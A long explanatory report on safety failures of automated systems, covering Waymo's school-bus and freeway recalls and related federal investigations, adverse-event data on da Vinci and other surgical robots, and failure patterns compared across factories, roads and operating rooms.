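Waymo traced the first known case to September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued past its stop arm. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. It decided to issue a recall on December 2 and filed it on December 10, after all the vehicles had been fixed. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

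In late November an NHTSA official asked Waymo about 19 incidents in the Austin school district, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). The district's lawyer wrote that in one of them the car passed a school bus "while the student was still in the road" (Michigan Public, 2025). Austin asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children traveled to and from school. By late January the district had counted 23 incidents and Atlanta's schools nine since May 2025 (Education Week, 2026). If any of Atlanta's nine happened before the August release, Waymo's explanation can't account for all of them.

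These incidents would not have appeared in the federal crash data, because none of them involved a crash. In Austin, the evidence came from cameras on the buses.

### Did the fix hold?

The violations continued after the update. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix.

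Incident counts from before and after the fix aren't directly comparable. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo replaced it, while NHTSA may have had many more months of incidents to count afterward. Waymo's fleet also grew, so the violations may have become rarer per mile.

The figures needed to check this aren't public because NHTSA marked both the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Austin's early list can't account for the majority, since the district had recorded 19 of its first 23 incidents by late November 2025. The later incidents must come from the months after that, other cities or Waymo's own files.

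Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. If so, its later updates may have worked better, but this is fairly weak evidence that the cars now behave correctly, because schools close for the summer and a citation usually depends on someone recording the car and reporting it.

The December recall evidently didn't end the problem, but it may have fixed the defect that Waymo described. NHTSA hasn't determined what caused the later incidents. At least one involved human error.

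### The remote agent's answer

When a driverless car's software has low confidence about what to do, it can request remote assistance. A person elsewhere then answers a question or suggests a route, but the software still drives the car.

On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.

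The immediate failure here was the human backup. The car had already stopped, which was safe and legal, and the human's answer set it moving again. The November update, which stopped the software from prioritizing getting out of a bus's way, wouldn't necessarily have prevented this. Waymo could require a second confirmation before a car passes anything that might be a school bus, or have the car wait until the bus leaves.

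The NTSB hasn't explained why the agent was wrong. The agent may have had a poor view of the bus, misunderstood the question or been careless. Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning, four before the Waymo and one after it. A traffic camera would have recorded six similar violations, and only Waymo's own logs could show that one of them began with a question to the agent in Michigan.

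The NTSB later added a March 25 incident to its investigation, according to Audacy. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has also raised concerns about how driverless-car companies use remote staff. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The investigation opened in January 2026, so the NTSB may not publish a probable cause until 2027 or early 2028.

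### Recalls as a record of software failures

Driverless cars rarely go back to a garage for a recall. Waymo, for example, owns its fleet and can update the software or restrict where the cars drive. The recalls are therefore mostly useful as a public list of software errors, including those that never caused a crash.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars could do | Likely failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
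| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stop for a school bus, then drive on too soon | Prediction and planning | Software update; NHTSA is reviewing whether it worked |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Detect deep water on a faster road and slow down without stopping | Planning | Limits on where and when cars drove; final fix in development when filed |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed | Perception, perhaps also planning | Limits on freeway driving; final fix in development when filed |
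| November 2026 | 4,488 | Enter closed freeway lanes | Not established | Cars off freeways; no final fix |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Fail to stay stopped for police hand signals | Not established | Update reportedly installed |

The flood recall followed a single event on April 20, 2026, when an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected that the water might be too deep, and drove on at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes what the car did but doesn't explain why its software allowed it to continue. Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank. The school-bus filing also left that field blank but explained the mechanism elsewhere. If the car had stalled in the water, a one-line report would have recorded only that a vehicle entered a flooded road, and a reader could reasonably have assumed that it hadn't detected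 the flood.

The freeway recalls are harder to interpret. In June, Waymo promised an update that would detect construction zones and keep cars out of them, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that some of the cars had driven past ramp-closure signs. A crash in a construction zone might have been recorded in the federal data only as a collision with a fixed object or a work vehicle.

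Waymo restricted freeway driving in the meantime, but its cars were evidently back on California freeways by November, when the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, three cars had entered construction zones near Burlingame, and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic.

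Days later, Waymo issued two more recalls (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The closed-lane recall came after its cars entered closed lanes 11 times (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from that problem. It isn't clear whether the June remedy failed or the November recall concerns a different fault. For now, keeping the cars off freeways is a more dependable fix than an untested update.

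The number of recalls is a poor measure of how often the software fails. One flooded road led to a recall decision in four days, while the school-bus decision came ten weeks after the first known incident and followed a dozen citations. A company that recalls its cars promptly can also look worse than one that installs an update without a recall. The number of vehicles recalled doesn't measure failures either. Waymo lists every car running the affected software, so the rise from 3,067 to 4,488 mostly reflects a bigger fleet.

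### The child in Santa Monica and two deaths

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had gotten out of a car that was waiting in a line of traffic and run into the road between two vehicles. The empty Waymo was traveling at 17 mph and braked before hitting her. She reported minor injuries, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

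The sequence of events is mostly undisputed, but there is disagreement over whether the car was at fault. EVMagz reported that Waymo estimates an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph, faster than its car did. That comparison appears to be about how quickly a driver reacts once the child is visible. NHTSA is also asking whether the car should already have been going more slowly, given the children, crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby, according to its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

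The limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. At 15 mph, the car's braking distance would have been 22% shorter. If NHTSA decides the car was going too fast for the conditions, the failure will be in planning, and a report that a child ran out from between parked cars would not have shown this. Neither agency had published a conclusion by early December 2026.

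Counts of fatal crashes need the same care, because they can include crashes that the driverless car didn't cause. According to Shaban, the first fatal US crash involving a driverless car with nobody in the driver's seat happened when a speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo. A passenger in another car died.

A more recent death involved a Tesla with Level 2 driver assistance, not a driverless car. In June 2026 the car left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and killed a 76-year-old woman in her home. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. But *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that NTSB found he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The crash could still fall within the 30-second window in NHTSA's order, in which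 case a one-line report could have listed it without mentioning the pedal.

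## What do adverse event reports show about surgical robots?

Most adverse event reports about surgical robots describe a broken or faulty tool and no harm to the patient. About one in ten describes an instrument that moved unexpectedly, failed to respond or otherwise behaved in a way the surgeon didn't intend. The reports include far more near misses than factory or crash records do, but they are harder to interpret when someone is hurt, because surgical patients are often already ill and some would have had complications whatever tools the surgeon used.

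### From the surgeon's hands to the instrument

Most of the research concerns the da Vinci, Intuitive Surgical's robot. It has a surgeon console, a vision cart and a patient cart with four arms, according to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci* (2026), a recall record from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An operation depends on a chain of steps:

1. The surgeon looks into a viewer at the console and moves the hand controls. Taking their head out of the viewer stops the instruments.
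2. Software turns the hand movements into instrument movements and checks the system for faults.
3. Motors on the patient cart move the arms, which hold a camera and up to three instruments inside the patient.
4. Cables in each instrument move its tip. Some tips also carry an electric current to cut or seal tissue.
5. The camera sends a picture back to the viewer.

Faults can occur at every step. Software can halt the system, a screw in an arm can bend, a cable can snap, insulation can crack and the picture can disappear. The staff beside the patient can connect a cable wrongly or make a mistake while changing an instrument. Losing the picture is especially serious because the surgeon can't see the patient directly from the console and has traditionally felt little through the controls. The da Vinci 5, which the FDA cleared in March 2024, introduced instruments with force feedback, according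 to Benson and Burstein in *Device Name*.

### What 10,624 reports described

The founding study is *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), by Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues. They wrote software that searched 2.9 million records in MAUDE, the FDA's database of device reports, for the names of surgical robots and their makers. The software then searched the narratives for terms from dictionaries of injuries, operations and malfunctions, and accounted for negation so that "no patient injury" wouldn't count as an injury. The researchers checked the results by hand at each stage.

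There were 10,624 adverse event reports about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, including 144 of deaths, 1,391 of injuries and 8,061 of malfunctions. The other 1,028 had no clear label. American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in that period, so there were roughly six reports per 1,000 operations.

The table shows the types of malfunction. "Conversion" means the surgeon stopped using the robot and finished the operation by hand, through small incisions or a large one. Some reports belong to more than one row.

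| Malfunction | Reports | Share of all reports | Injuries | Deaths | Conversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnt or broken pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 14.7% | 119 | 1 | 38 |
| Electrical arcing or a damaged tip cover | 1,111 | 10.5% | 193 | 0 | 18 |
| Unintended operation of an instrument | 1,078 | 10.1% | 52 | 2 | 93 |
| System error | 536 | 5.0% | 23 | 1 | 330 |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 2.6% | 18 | 0 | 145 |
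| Other, such as a snapped cable or faulty power supply | 5,092 | 47.9% | 55 | 1 | 62 |

Arcing was the malfunction most likely to injure someone. About 17% of arcing reports involved an injury, compared with 8% of reports of broken pieces falling into the patient. Arcing happens when electric current jumps from the instrument, for example through a hole in its insulating cover, and it can burn tissue the surgeon did not mean to touch. When a piece falls in, the surgical team usually has to stop and search for it, which keeps the patient under anesthesia longer even if the piece does no damage.

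The "unintended operation" category includes uncontrolled movements, but also instruments that didn't work and instruments that the system failed to recognize. At most 1,078 reports therefore describe uncommanded movement, and the true number could be much lower. The study's abstract gives the category's share as 8.6%, which *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2026 review, repeats, but the study's main text and detailed counts give 10.1%.

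In a system error, the robot detects a problem and stops. This is usually safer than continuing, and the team can restart the robot if the error is recoverable. If it isn't, the surgeon has to change methods partway through the operation. Technical problems interrupted 1,104 operations in all. System errors and video problems made up only 7.4% of the reports but 59% of the switches to another surgical method and about 82% of the postponed operations.

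A count of malfunctions by official label would miss most of these stoppages, because reporters filed 468 of the 536 system errors and 236 of the 275 video problems under "other" rather than "malfunction". The often-repeated figure that 76% of reports were malfunctions comes from those labels. Judging by the narratives, technical problems account for 88% of reports.

### Why heart surgery looks worse

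Alemzadeh and colleagues also compared types of surgery using reports from 2007 to 2013. Heart, chest, head and neck operations had 52.2 reported deaths per 100,000 procedures, compared with 5.7 in gynecology, urology and general surgery. Their conversion rate was also three times as high. Their injury rate was only 27% higher, and the confidence interval for that figure just includes no difference.

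The researchers suggest that these operations are more complex and that surgeons use robots for them less often and with less experience. Head and neck surgeons also work close to large blood vessels and nerves, where bleeding is hard to control. This seems a better explanation than unreliable machines, since more frequent malfunctions in heart surgery should also cause more injuries. But heart patients are more likely to die than hysterectomy patients even without a robot, and the study doesn't compare robotic with conventional surgery.

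The number of operations used to calculate the rate is also uncertain. Intuitive didn't publish a separate count of heart, chest, head and neck operations, so the researchers subtracted gynecology, urology and general surgery from the total and assumed the rest were these operations. That left 74,709 procedures, less than 5% of the total, so a modest error in the other categories could change the rate considerably.

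### What has changed since 2013

In the largest recent study, *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery*, Hsieh and Huang (2025) found 66,651 reports from January 2015 to June 2025. The table compares their rates with those calculated from the earlier study's totals.

| Per 100,000 procedures | Alemzadeh and colleagues, 2000–2013 | Hsieh and Huang, 2015–2025 |
|---|---|---|
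| All reports | 609 | 420 |
| Injuries | 80 | 55 |
| Deaths | 8.3 | 3.1 |
| Conversions | 45 | 22 |
| Postponed or abandoned operations | 15 | 2.1 |

Every rate fell, but part of the drop may come from a change in the denominator. The earlier study divided by the number of American procedures. Hsieh and Huang divided by an estimated 15.9 million procedures, or about 1.5 million a year, which looks like a worldwide total. Surgeons worldwide performed about 1.8 million operations in 2022 with two da Vinci models, the X and Xi, according to *AUA 2025* (Pham, 2025), an account of a conference talk.

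MAUDE probably receives a smaller share of the reports from other countries. Suppose two-thirds of the 15.9 million operations took place in the United States and nearly all the reports came from there. The American rate would then be about 629 reports per 100,000 operations, slightly higher than before 2014, and the injury rate would be about 83. The death rate would still have fallen to 4.7 and the conversion rate to 33.

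The mix of reports doesn't depend on the number of operations. Injuries made up 13.1% of reports in both periods, while deaths fell from 1.4% to 0.7% and conversions from 7.3% to 5.2%. Better machines and more experienced surgeons could explain the declines, but so could a shift toward routine operations on healthier patients, or more reports of trivial faults.

Reporting habits can change these figures. In the earlier study, total reports averaged about 550 per 100,000 procedures from 2004 to 2011 and reached about 1,000 in 2013, while the rate of injuries and deaths barely changed. Alemzadeh and colleagues link the jump to a 2012 change in how Intuitive reported broken cables and to publicity about the safety of robotic surgery. FDA planned to replace MAUDE with a combined database, AEMS, in May 2026, which may cause another break in the data.

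Other sources better show how often the machines fail. Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani (2025), in *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system*, pooled 25 studies covering 3.3 million procedures and found malfunctions in 1.0% of them. Instruments failed about four times as often as the console or patient cart. Malfunctions injured roughly one patient in 10,000.

Intuitive's own system data shows even more problems, though most were probably minor. Pham reports that 2.45% of X and Xi operations in 2022 produced at least one alert that called for troubleshooting. That is about 45,000 operations in one year, compared with 66,651 MAUDE reports in ten and a half years. Surgical teams abandoned 0.07% of the operations, more than 30 times the rate in Hsieh and Huang's data. An abandoned operation doesn't necessarily need a report, so underreporting doesn't explain the whole difference.

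### Newer robots

The da Vinci SP passes its camera and instruments through a single incision. Hsieh and Huang found that it had about 30 times as many injury reports per procedure as the X and Xi, 6 times as many deaths and 9 times as many conversions.

The true difference is probably smaller. Surgeons may use the SP for different operations, and they had less time to get used to it. A few hospitals that report every complication could also raise the rate for a robot in limited use. The much smaller ratio for deaths fits that explanation, since any hospital is likely to report a death it connects with the device. The researchers recommend registries, which follow every patient rather than only reported cases.

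For most of MAUDE's history, almost all its reports on soft-tissue surgical robots have involved one company's machines, Intuitive's da Vinci systems. That is changing now that the FDA has authorized CMR Surgical's Versius, in 2024, and Medtronic's Hugo, in December 2025. *Comparative outcomes of Hugo RAS and Versius surgical systems versus da Vinci* (Thayalan, Toubasey and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies, mostly from Europe. In one comparison of prostate removals, the robot malfunctioned in 14% of Hugo operations and 0.5% of da Vinci ones. In a trial with 50 patients per robot, staff recorded 38 malfunctions with Versius, 20 with Hugo and 4 with da Vinci. Some took up to 16 minutes to resolve.

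Patient outcomes did not differ consistently, but the studies were too small to rule out a difference. Many of the surgeons were also still learning to use the new robots, and the reviewers rated 13 of the 19 studies at serious risk of bias. Still, malfunction reports per operation could rise in the United States as hospitals adopt these robots, even if the da Vinci doesn't get worse.

*Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found 521 MAUDE reports about robot-assisted hip replacements from 2017 to 2021. Hardware failures during the operation accounted for 55.7% of the events.

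### Failures without a warning

Recall notices often explain a fault much more clearly than individual reports do. Three recent notices from Intuitive involve failures that the robot didn't flag.

The first recall affects 47 da Vinci 5 consoles with outdated firmware in the viewer. The surgeon loses depth perception if one of the viewer's two displays fails, and the whole picture if both do. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall da Vinci Surgical System Model IS5000* (2026) warns that this can happen without the system registering a fault, so the instruments stay active. A surgeon who flinches when the screen goes dark could cut tissue by accident. The company told surgeons they could stop the instruments by taking their head out of the viewer or pressing the emergency stop. Bedside staff should then use a separate monitor to move the instruments somewhere safe.

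In another case, Intuitive introduced a faulty safety test after some arm failures in 2022. The test checked for bent ball screws, which help move the instrument in and out of the patient and can eventually break, but it didn't show service technicians whether an arm had passed or failed. Arms that had failed therefore stayed in use, and in November 2025 the company told customers to stop using the affected systems, according to the FDA.

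The most serious recall concerns a stapler that seals a blood vessel so the surgeon can cut it. FDA's *Surgical Stapler Reload Recall* describes cases in which the da Vinci indicated that the stapler had finished firing although the staple line was incomplete, and the cut vessel bled. By February 23, 2026, Intuitive had reported four serious injuries and one death. The company told MedTech Dive in March that it was still looking for the root cause.

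These faults would be hard to find by counting system errors, since the robot never reported any. The bleeding could also easily look like an ordinary complication of surgery until someone noticed that several cases involved the same staples.

### Why a report doesn't prove the robot did it

A MAUDE report means someone suspected a connection between a device and an injury, or was required to report a possible one. Some reports suggest a cause other than the robot. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* includes an example in which a surgeon misidentified the patient's anatomy and cut an artery, and the patient died. The death is recorded under "da Vinci" even though the robot may have followed the surgeon's movements exactly.

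Alemzadeh and colleagues read 86 death reports by hand. The reporters attributed 43 of the deaths to the inherent risks of surgery, 10 to the patient's medical history and 6 to mistakes by the surgical team. The remaining 27 reports contained too little information to assign a cause. At least 64 patients died after the operation, many from infection or bleeding.

Of 410 injury reports up to 2012, 254 (62%) involved a malfunction, but across the whole period the software found malfunctions in only 443 of 1,391 injury reports (32%). The FDA received 938 injury reports in 2013 alone, amid lawsuits and media coverage, and many of those probably described complications with no known fault in the robot.

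Even a confirmed malfunction may be only part of the cause of an injury. In one chest operation, an electronic component failed and triggered an error that the team couldn't clear. The surgeon apparently continued with someone moving the camera by hand instead of switching to conventional surgery. The operation became very long, the gas that kept the surgical space open escaped, and the patient was injured. A researcher could reasonably classify this case under hardware, training or the surgeon's decision.

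The reports are also some evidence that the robots contributed to some of the injuries and deaths. Earlier studies found complications in at least 2% of robotic operations, while MAUDE contained injury or death reports for less than 0.1%. Hospitals and manufacturers evidently choose which complications to report, presumably in part because they suspect the device.

The reporter can also wrongly rule out the device as the cause. Before anyone knew about the staples, a hospital could have recorded a death from that defect as bleeding, an inherent risk of surgery. An investigator would usually need to examine the instrument and the robot's logs to determine the cause, and ideally watch the video of the operation. Showing that robots make surgery more dangerous overall would require a comparison with similar patients who had the same operation without a robot, and MAUDE has no such comparison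 group.

### Software that guides the surgeon

Causation is even harder to establish when the software doesn't move anything. A navigation system shows the surgeon where an instrument is on a scan of the patient's body. If the display is wrong by a few millimeters, the surgeon can steer a working instrument into an artery.

The main recent example is the TruDi Navigation System, which surgeons use in sinus operations. Its seller, Acclarent, added machine learning in 2021. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, found that the FDA received eight reports about the device in the roughly three years before the change and at least 100 afterward. The later reports describe at least 10 injuries between late 2021 and November 2025. Most allege that the system gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments.

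These reports rose from about three a year to 25. Without the number of operations, we can't tell how much of the increase came from wider use. Reporting may also have changed. Between 2006 and 2013, reports about surgical robots rose 32-fold and procedures only 10-fold, yet the rate of injuries and deaths stayed about the same.

The published descriptions of the reports don't show whether the AI caused the incorrect instrument locations. Acclarent described the AI as identifying parts of the patient's anatomy and calculating the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chose. The device was already tracking instruments before 2021, so an incorrect location could come from the AI, the older tracking system, or a poor match between the scan and the patient's head.

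Two patients who had strokes after sinus surgery have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One of them alleges that Acclarent set a goal of "only 80% accuracy" for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the system. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the device or its AI and the injuries. According to the suits, the same surgeon performed both operations, so the two cases are weaker evidence of a pattern than cases from different surgeons would be. Reuters couldn't verify the claims, and a court order keeps some supporting documents private.

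The FDA says its reports are often incomplete and can't be used alone to assign blame. That is correct, but for the same reason Integra can't use them alone to clear the AI. The most useful evidence would be the system's record of what it displayed during each operation, along with the number of operations before and after the software changed.

Recalls provide some evidence about AI devices in general, though most of it comes from outside surgery. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* reports that software design was the leading cause of AI device recalls, at 42%, compared with 6% for all devices that reached the market by the same route. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts 113 recalls of 40 devices, 85 of which involved software. AI devices have more software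 that can fail than other devices do, so these figures don't show that the learned part failed. Reuters found at least 1,401 FDA reports about devices on the agency's AI list, but only about 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

Reuters also reported that most AI devices don't have to be tested on patients before sale, and that an FDA unit specializing in medical AI had lost about 15 of its 40 scientists. A spokesperson for the health department, which includes the FDA, replied that the agency holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product and is still recruiting.

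AI guidance is spreading to other operations. In July 2026, Smith+Nephew announced that the FDA had authorized TESSA, which uses AI to build a 3D model of a joint from a patient's scans and overlays it on live video during keyhole surgery (Eydis, 2026, *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform*). An error in the model or its alignment with the video could mislead a surgeon much as a wrong instrument location could.

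### How much surgery robots do alone

Adverse event reports show very little about surgical robots, at least those that American hospitals can buy. The FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* describes the typical robotic device as "not actually a robot".

Researchers grade surgical robots on a different autonomy scale from the one for cars. At Level 1 the robot assists while the surgeon stays in continuous control. At Level 3 it can prepare a plan and carry it out once the surgeon approves. MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*, a trade guide, reports that about 86% of the surgical robots the FDA has cleared are at Level 1 and 6% at Level 3. It also reports that the FDA has recognized machine learning in only two of the systems, though more companies advertise it.

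The existing reports therefore contain little evidence about robots that choose where to cut. But the FDA is preparing for more autonomy. In September 2026 it published 50 pages of draft guidance for companies seeking clearance for a surgical robot, on topics including delays between the controls and the instruments, motion control, software and training. It also scheduled a workshop for December 2 and 3 on robots that can act autonomously or that surgeons can operate remotely (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). Guidance on AI and surgical robots is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

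## Which failure patterns recur across factories, roads and operating rooms?

No failure pattern has strong evidence in all three settings. The closest is when a machine works as designed but acts on incorrect information about its surroundings. Detailed accounts from factories and roads describe this clearly, but the surgical evidence is thin and partly disputed. Surgical reports mostly describe broken parts, which rarely explain injuries in factories or on roads. Some of these similarities and differences may come from how people classify accidents, because analysts often disagree about causes even with the same evidence.

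### Broken parts and unsafe interactions

Accident investigators have traditionally looked for the part that failed. This works well for a snapped cable in a surgical instrument but badly for the 1987 palletizer death, in which the light beam, controller and motors all apparently worked properly.

Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, distinguishes accidents caused by component failure from "system accidents", in which every part meets its specification but the parts interact dangerously. One example is a chemical reactor in England. Its programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all controls as they were. A sensor signaled low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm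 and kept the water at a trickle, so the reactor overheated and vented its contents into the air. More reliable parts wouldn't have prevented this, but a rule that the water valve must always open before the catalyst valve would have.

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Any controller, whether a person or a computer, needs a goal, a way to act, a model of the thing it controls, and information about its current state. According to Leveson, system accidents most often happen when the model differs from the real state. A robot's model can be as simple as the palletizer's, which amounted to a rule to keep running while the beam was clear. People also rely on models. The co-worker who reset a robot from its control panel in 2024 believed that the enclosure was empty.

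A model can also start out right and become wrong. Leveson uses the term "asynchronous evolution" for a change to one part of a system without the necessary changes elsewhere. The Ariane 5 rocket flew a different trajectory from the Ariane 4 but kept the older rocket's inertial reference software, and its first flight failed. Waymo's school-bus problem followed the same pattern. The company changed how its cars predicted other road users' intentions but kept an older rule about staying out of a bus's way.

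The two kinds of accident can overlap. In Intuitive's case, the bent screw was a broken part, but the robot arm stayed in use because the safety test didn't show technicians which arms had failed. Leveson's approach also covers broken parts, by asking why nothing contained the failure. Whether it prevents more accidents than older methods is still uncertain. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) describes scientific comparisons with traditional tools as only beginning.

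### The jobs left to people

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Operators must then watch for rare faults, which even a motivated person can't do well for more than about half an hour. When a fault occurs, they must take over with skills that have faded from disuse and little sense of what the process has been doing. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to build that sense. A remote agent who gets a query from a stopped car presumably has much less time.

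Bainbridge's argument fits the three settings unevenly. Factory workers get the leftover jobs, such as clearing jams, but those jobs are dangerous mainly because of where the worker has to stand. Faded skill doesn't explain the 1984 death of an operator with 15 years' experience. In surgery, a robot that stops partway through an operation leaves the surgeon to finish by another method, which is close to what Bainbridge described. But adverse event reports don't show whether surgeons had lost any of their conventional skills.

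The fatal Uber crash in Tempe is the clearest match. Macrae (2022) notes in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* that Uber's safety drivers worked shifts of about eight hours and had to take a break only after 4.5 hours of continuous driving, nine times Bainbridge's limit. But the job may have been less monotonous than the ones Bainbridge had in mind, because press reports suggested the cars needed a human to intervene every one to three miles.

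Macrae analyzed 48 reports and other documents about that crash and sorted the contributing factors into five sources of risk:

- **Structural:** a failure in one part of the system spread quickly to others, as when errors in classification upset the car's predictions.
- **Organizational:** Uber had no formal safety management system and no dedicated safety manager for its test operations.
- **Technological:** the software had design flaws, such as the lost tracking history.
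- **Epistemic**, meaning gaps in what the company knew: some serious near misses reportedly waited days for review, and a manager warned that the fleet had outgrown the staff available to analyze them.
- **Cultural:** the company reportedly treated miles driven as a measure of progress.

Macrae identifies 24 narrower patterns within these five groups. That is a lot to draw from one crash, and Macrae calls the framework provisional. Some of the patterns appear elsewhere, such as pressure to keep production moving, which was also evident at Ajin's auto-parts plant. But a workers' compensation narrative of one to three sentences is too short to describe company culture, so we can't conclude much from its absence there. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) extended the framework to AI in health care, but it used the five groups as its starting template,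 so it's weak evidence that someone starting from scratch would find the same five.

### Six patterns compared

In the table, "well supported" means that at least two detailed accounts, or a count across many cases, establish the pattern. "Weak" means that there is only one good case, the cause is disputed, or the link to harm is indirect. "Absent" means that the main studies, investigations and recalls for that setting contain no clear example.

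| Pattern | Factories and warehouses | Roads | Operating rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm when people step in during non-routine work | Well supported: at least 24 of 41 US robot deaths involved maintenance | Weak: a remote agent's wrong answer about a school bus | Weak: a chest operation that continued with someone moving the camera by hand |
| Machine acts correctly on a wrong picture of the situation | Well supported: the palletizer and the driverless forklift | Well supported: Tempe, the Cruise dragging and the school buses | Weak: disputed errors in sinus navigation |
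| Machine senses people late, wrongly or not at all | Well supported: the 1984 robot and the forklift | Well supported: Tempe and Cruise | Absent |
| Harmful behavior after a fault or contact | Well supported: the 1984 robot kept pressing, and the forklift moved again | Weak: Cruise | Weak: instruments that stay active when the picture fails |
| Worn or broken hardware | Weak: sensor faults that drew workers into cells | Absent | Well supported: broken pieces and electrical arcing |
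| Software or layout change removes a protection | Weak: a disabled scanner on a machine that wasn't a robot arm | Well supported: Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking, and a Waymo update affected stops for school buses | Weak: machine learning added to sinus navigation, with the cause disputed |

The rows aren't independent. The Tempe crash supports three of them, so the table contains fewer separate findings than it appears to.

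The wrong-picture pattern is also so broad that almost any software accident could be made to fit it. It's useful only if some accidents clearly don't fit. The Waymo that drove into floodwater doesn't, because it had detected that the water might be too deep and continued anyway. The case in which a surgeon misidentified a patient's anatomy and cut an artery doesn't fit either, because the robot had no picture of the anatomy that could be wrong.

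The first row combines two different problems. In factories, the person who intervenes is usually the one who gets hurt, and cutting the power would normally protect them. Intervening on roads or in operating rooms puts someone else at risk, and cutting the power may make things worse. Lessons about lockout therefore don't apply to a remote driving center, even though both belong in the same row.

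Accidents that followed a fault or contact suggest that no single response is always safe. Cruise's car should have stayed where it was. The 1984 robot stalled when it should have backed away from the man it was pressing against a pole. When a surgical robot stops, the surgeon may lose the use of its instruments mid-operation. The English reactor's rule of leaving everything alone would probably have been harmless at most other times. Designers have to decide how the machine should respond in each situation, and the machine has to detect which situation it's in.

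Sensing people is absent from the surgical column mainly because nobody gives a remotely controlled instrument that job. The surgeon does the looking.

### Patterns that don't carry over

Broken instruments are prominent in surgical records partly because they are small, have thin cables and work inside a patient, where even a tiny fragment matters. The reporting rules also differ, since a factory can throw away a broken gripper without telling OSHA.

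We can partly correct for this by looking only at surgical reports that involve an injury. Broken pieces and arcing account for up to 312 of the 1,391 injury reports from 2000 to 2013, or about 22%. Hardware failures therefore remain prominent even when the threshold is closer to the one used for factories, and nothing comparable has emerged from the factory studies.

In the typical road crash, another vehicle hits a driverless car that is stopped or moving slowly. How often this pattern appears in the records also depends partly on reporting rules. If a person drives a forklift into a parked warehouse robot and nobody gets hurt, no federal workplace rule requires a report.

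Even among the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless vehicle is usually the one that gets hit. This is probably because a robotaxi spends its day among thousands of drivers who may not be paying attention, whereas a fenced robot has no traffic around it. The nearest factory equivalent may be the Ohio claims in which a worker struck an object, though the object wasn't necessarily a robot.

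### Would another analyst find the same patterns?

A skeptic could argue that the shared patterns come from how people record and classify incidents. Investigators fill in forms about what the person was doing, so they find a person doing something wrong. Analysts then sort these findings into categories they already believe in, and similar categories produce similar patterns in very different industries.

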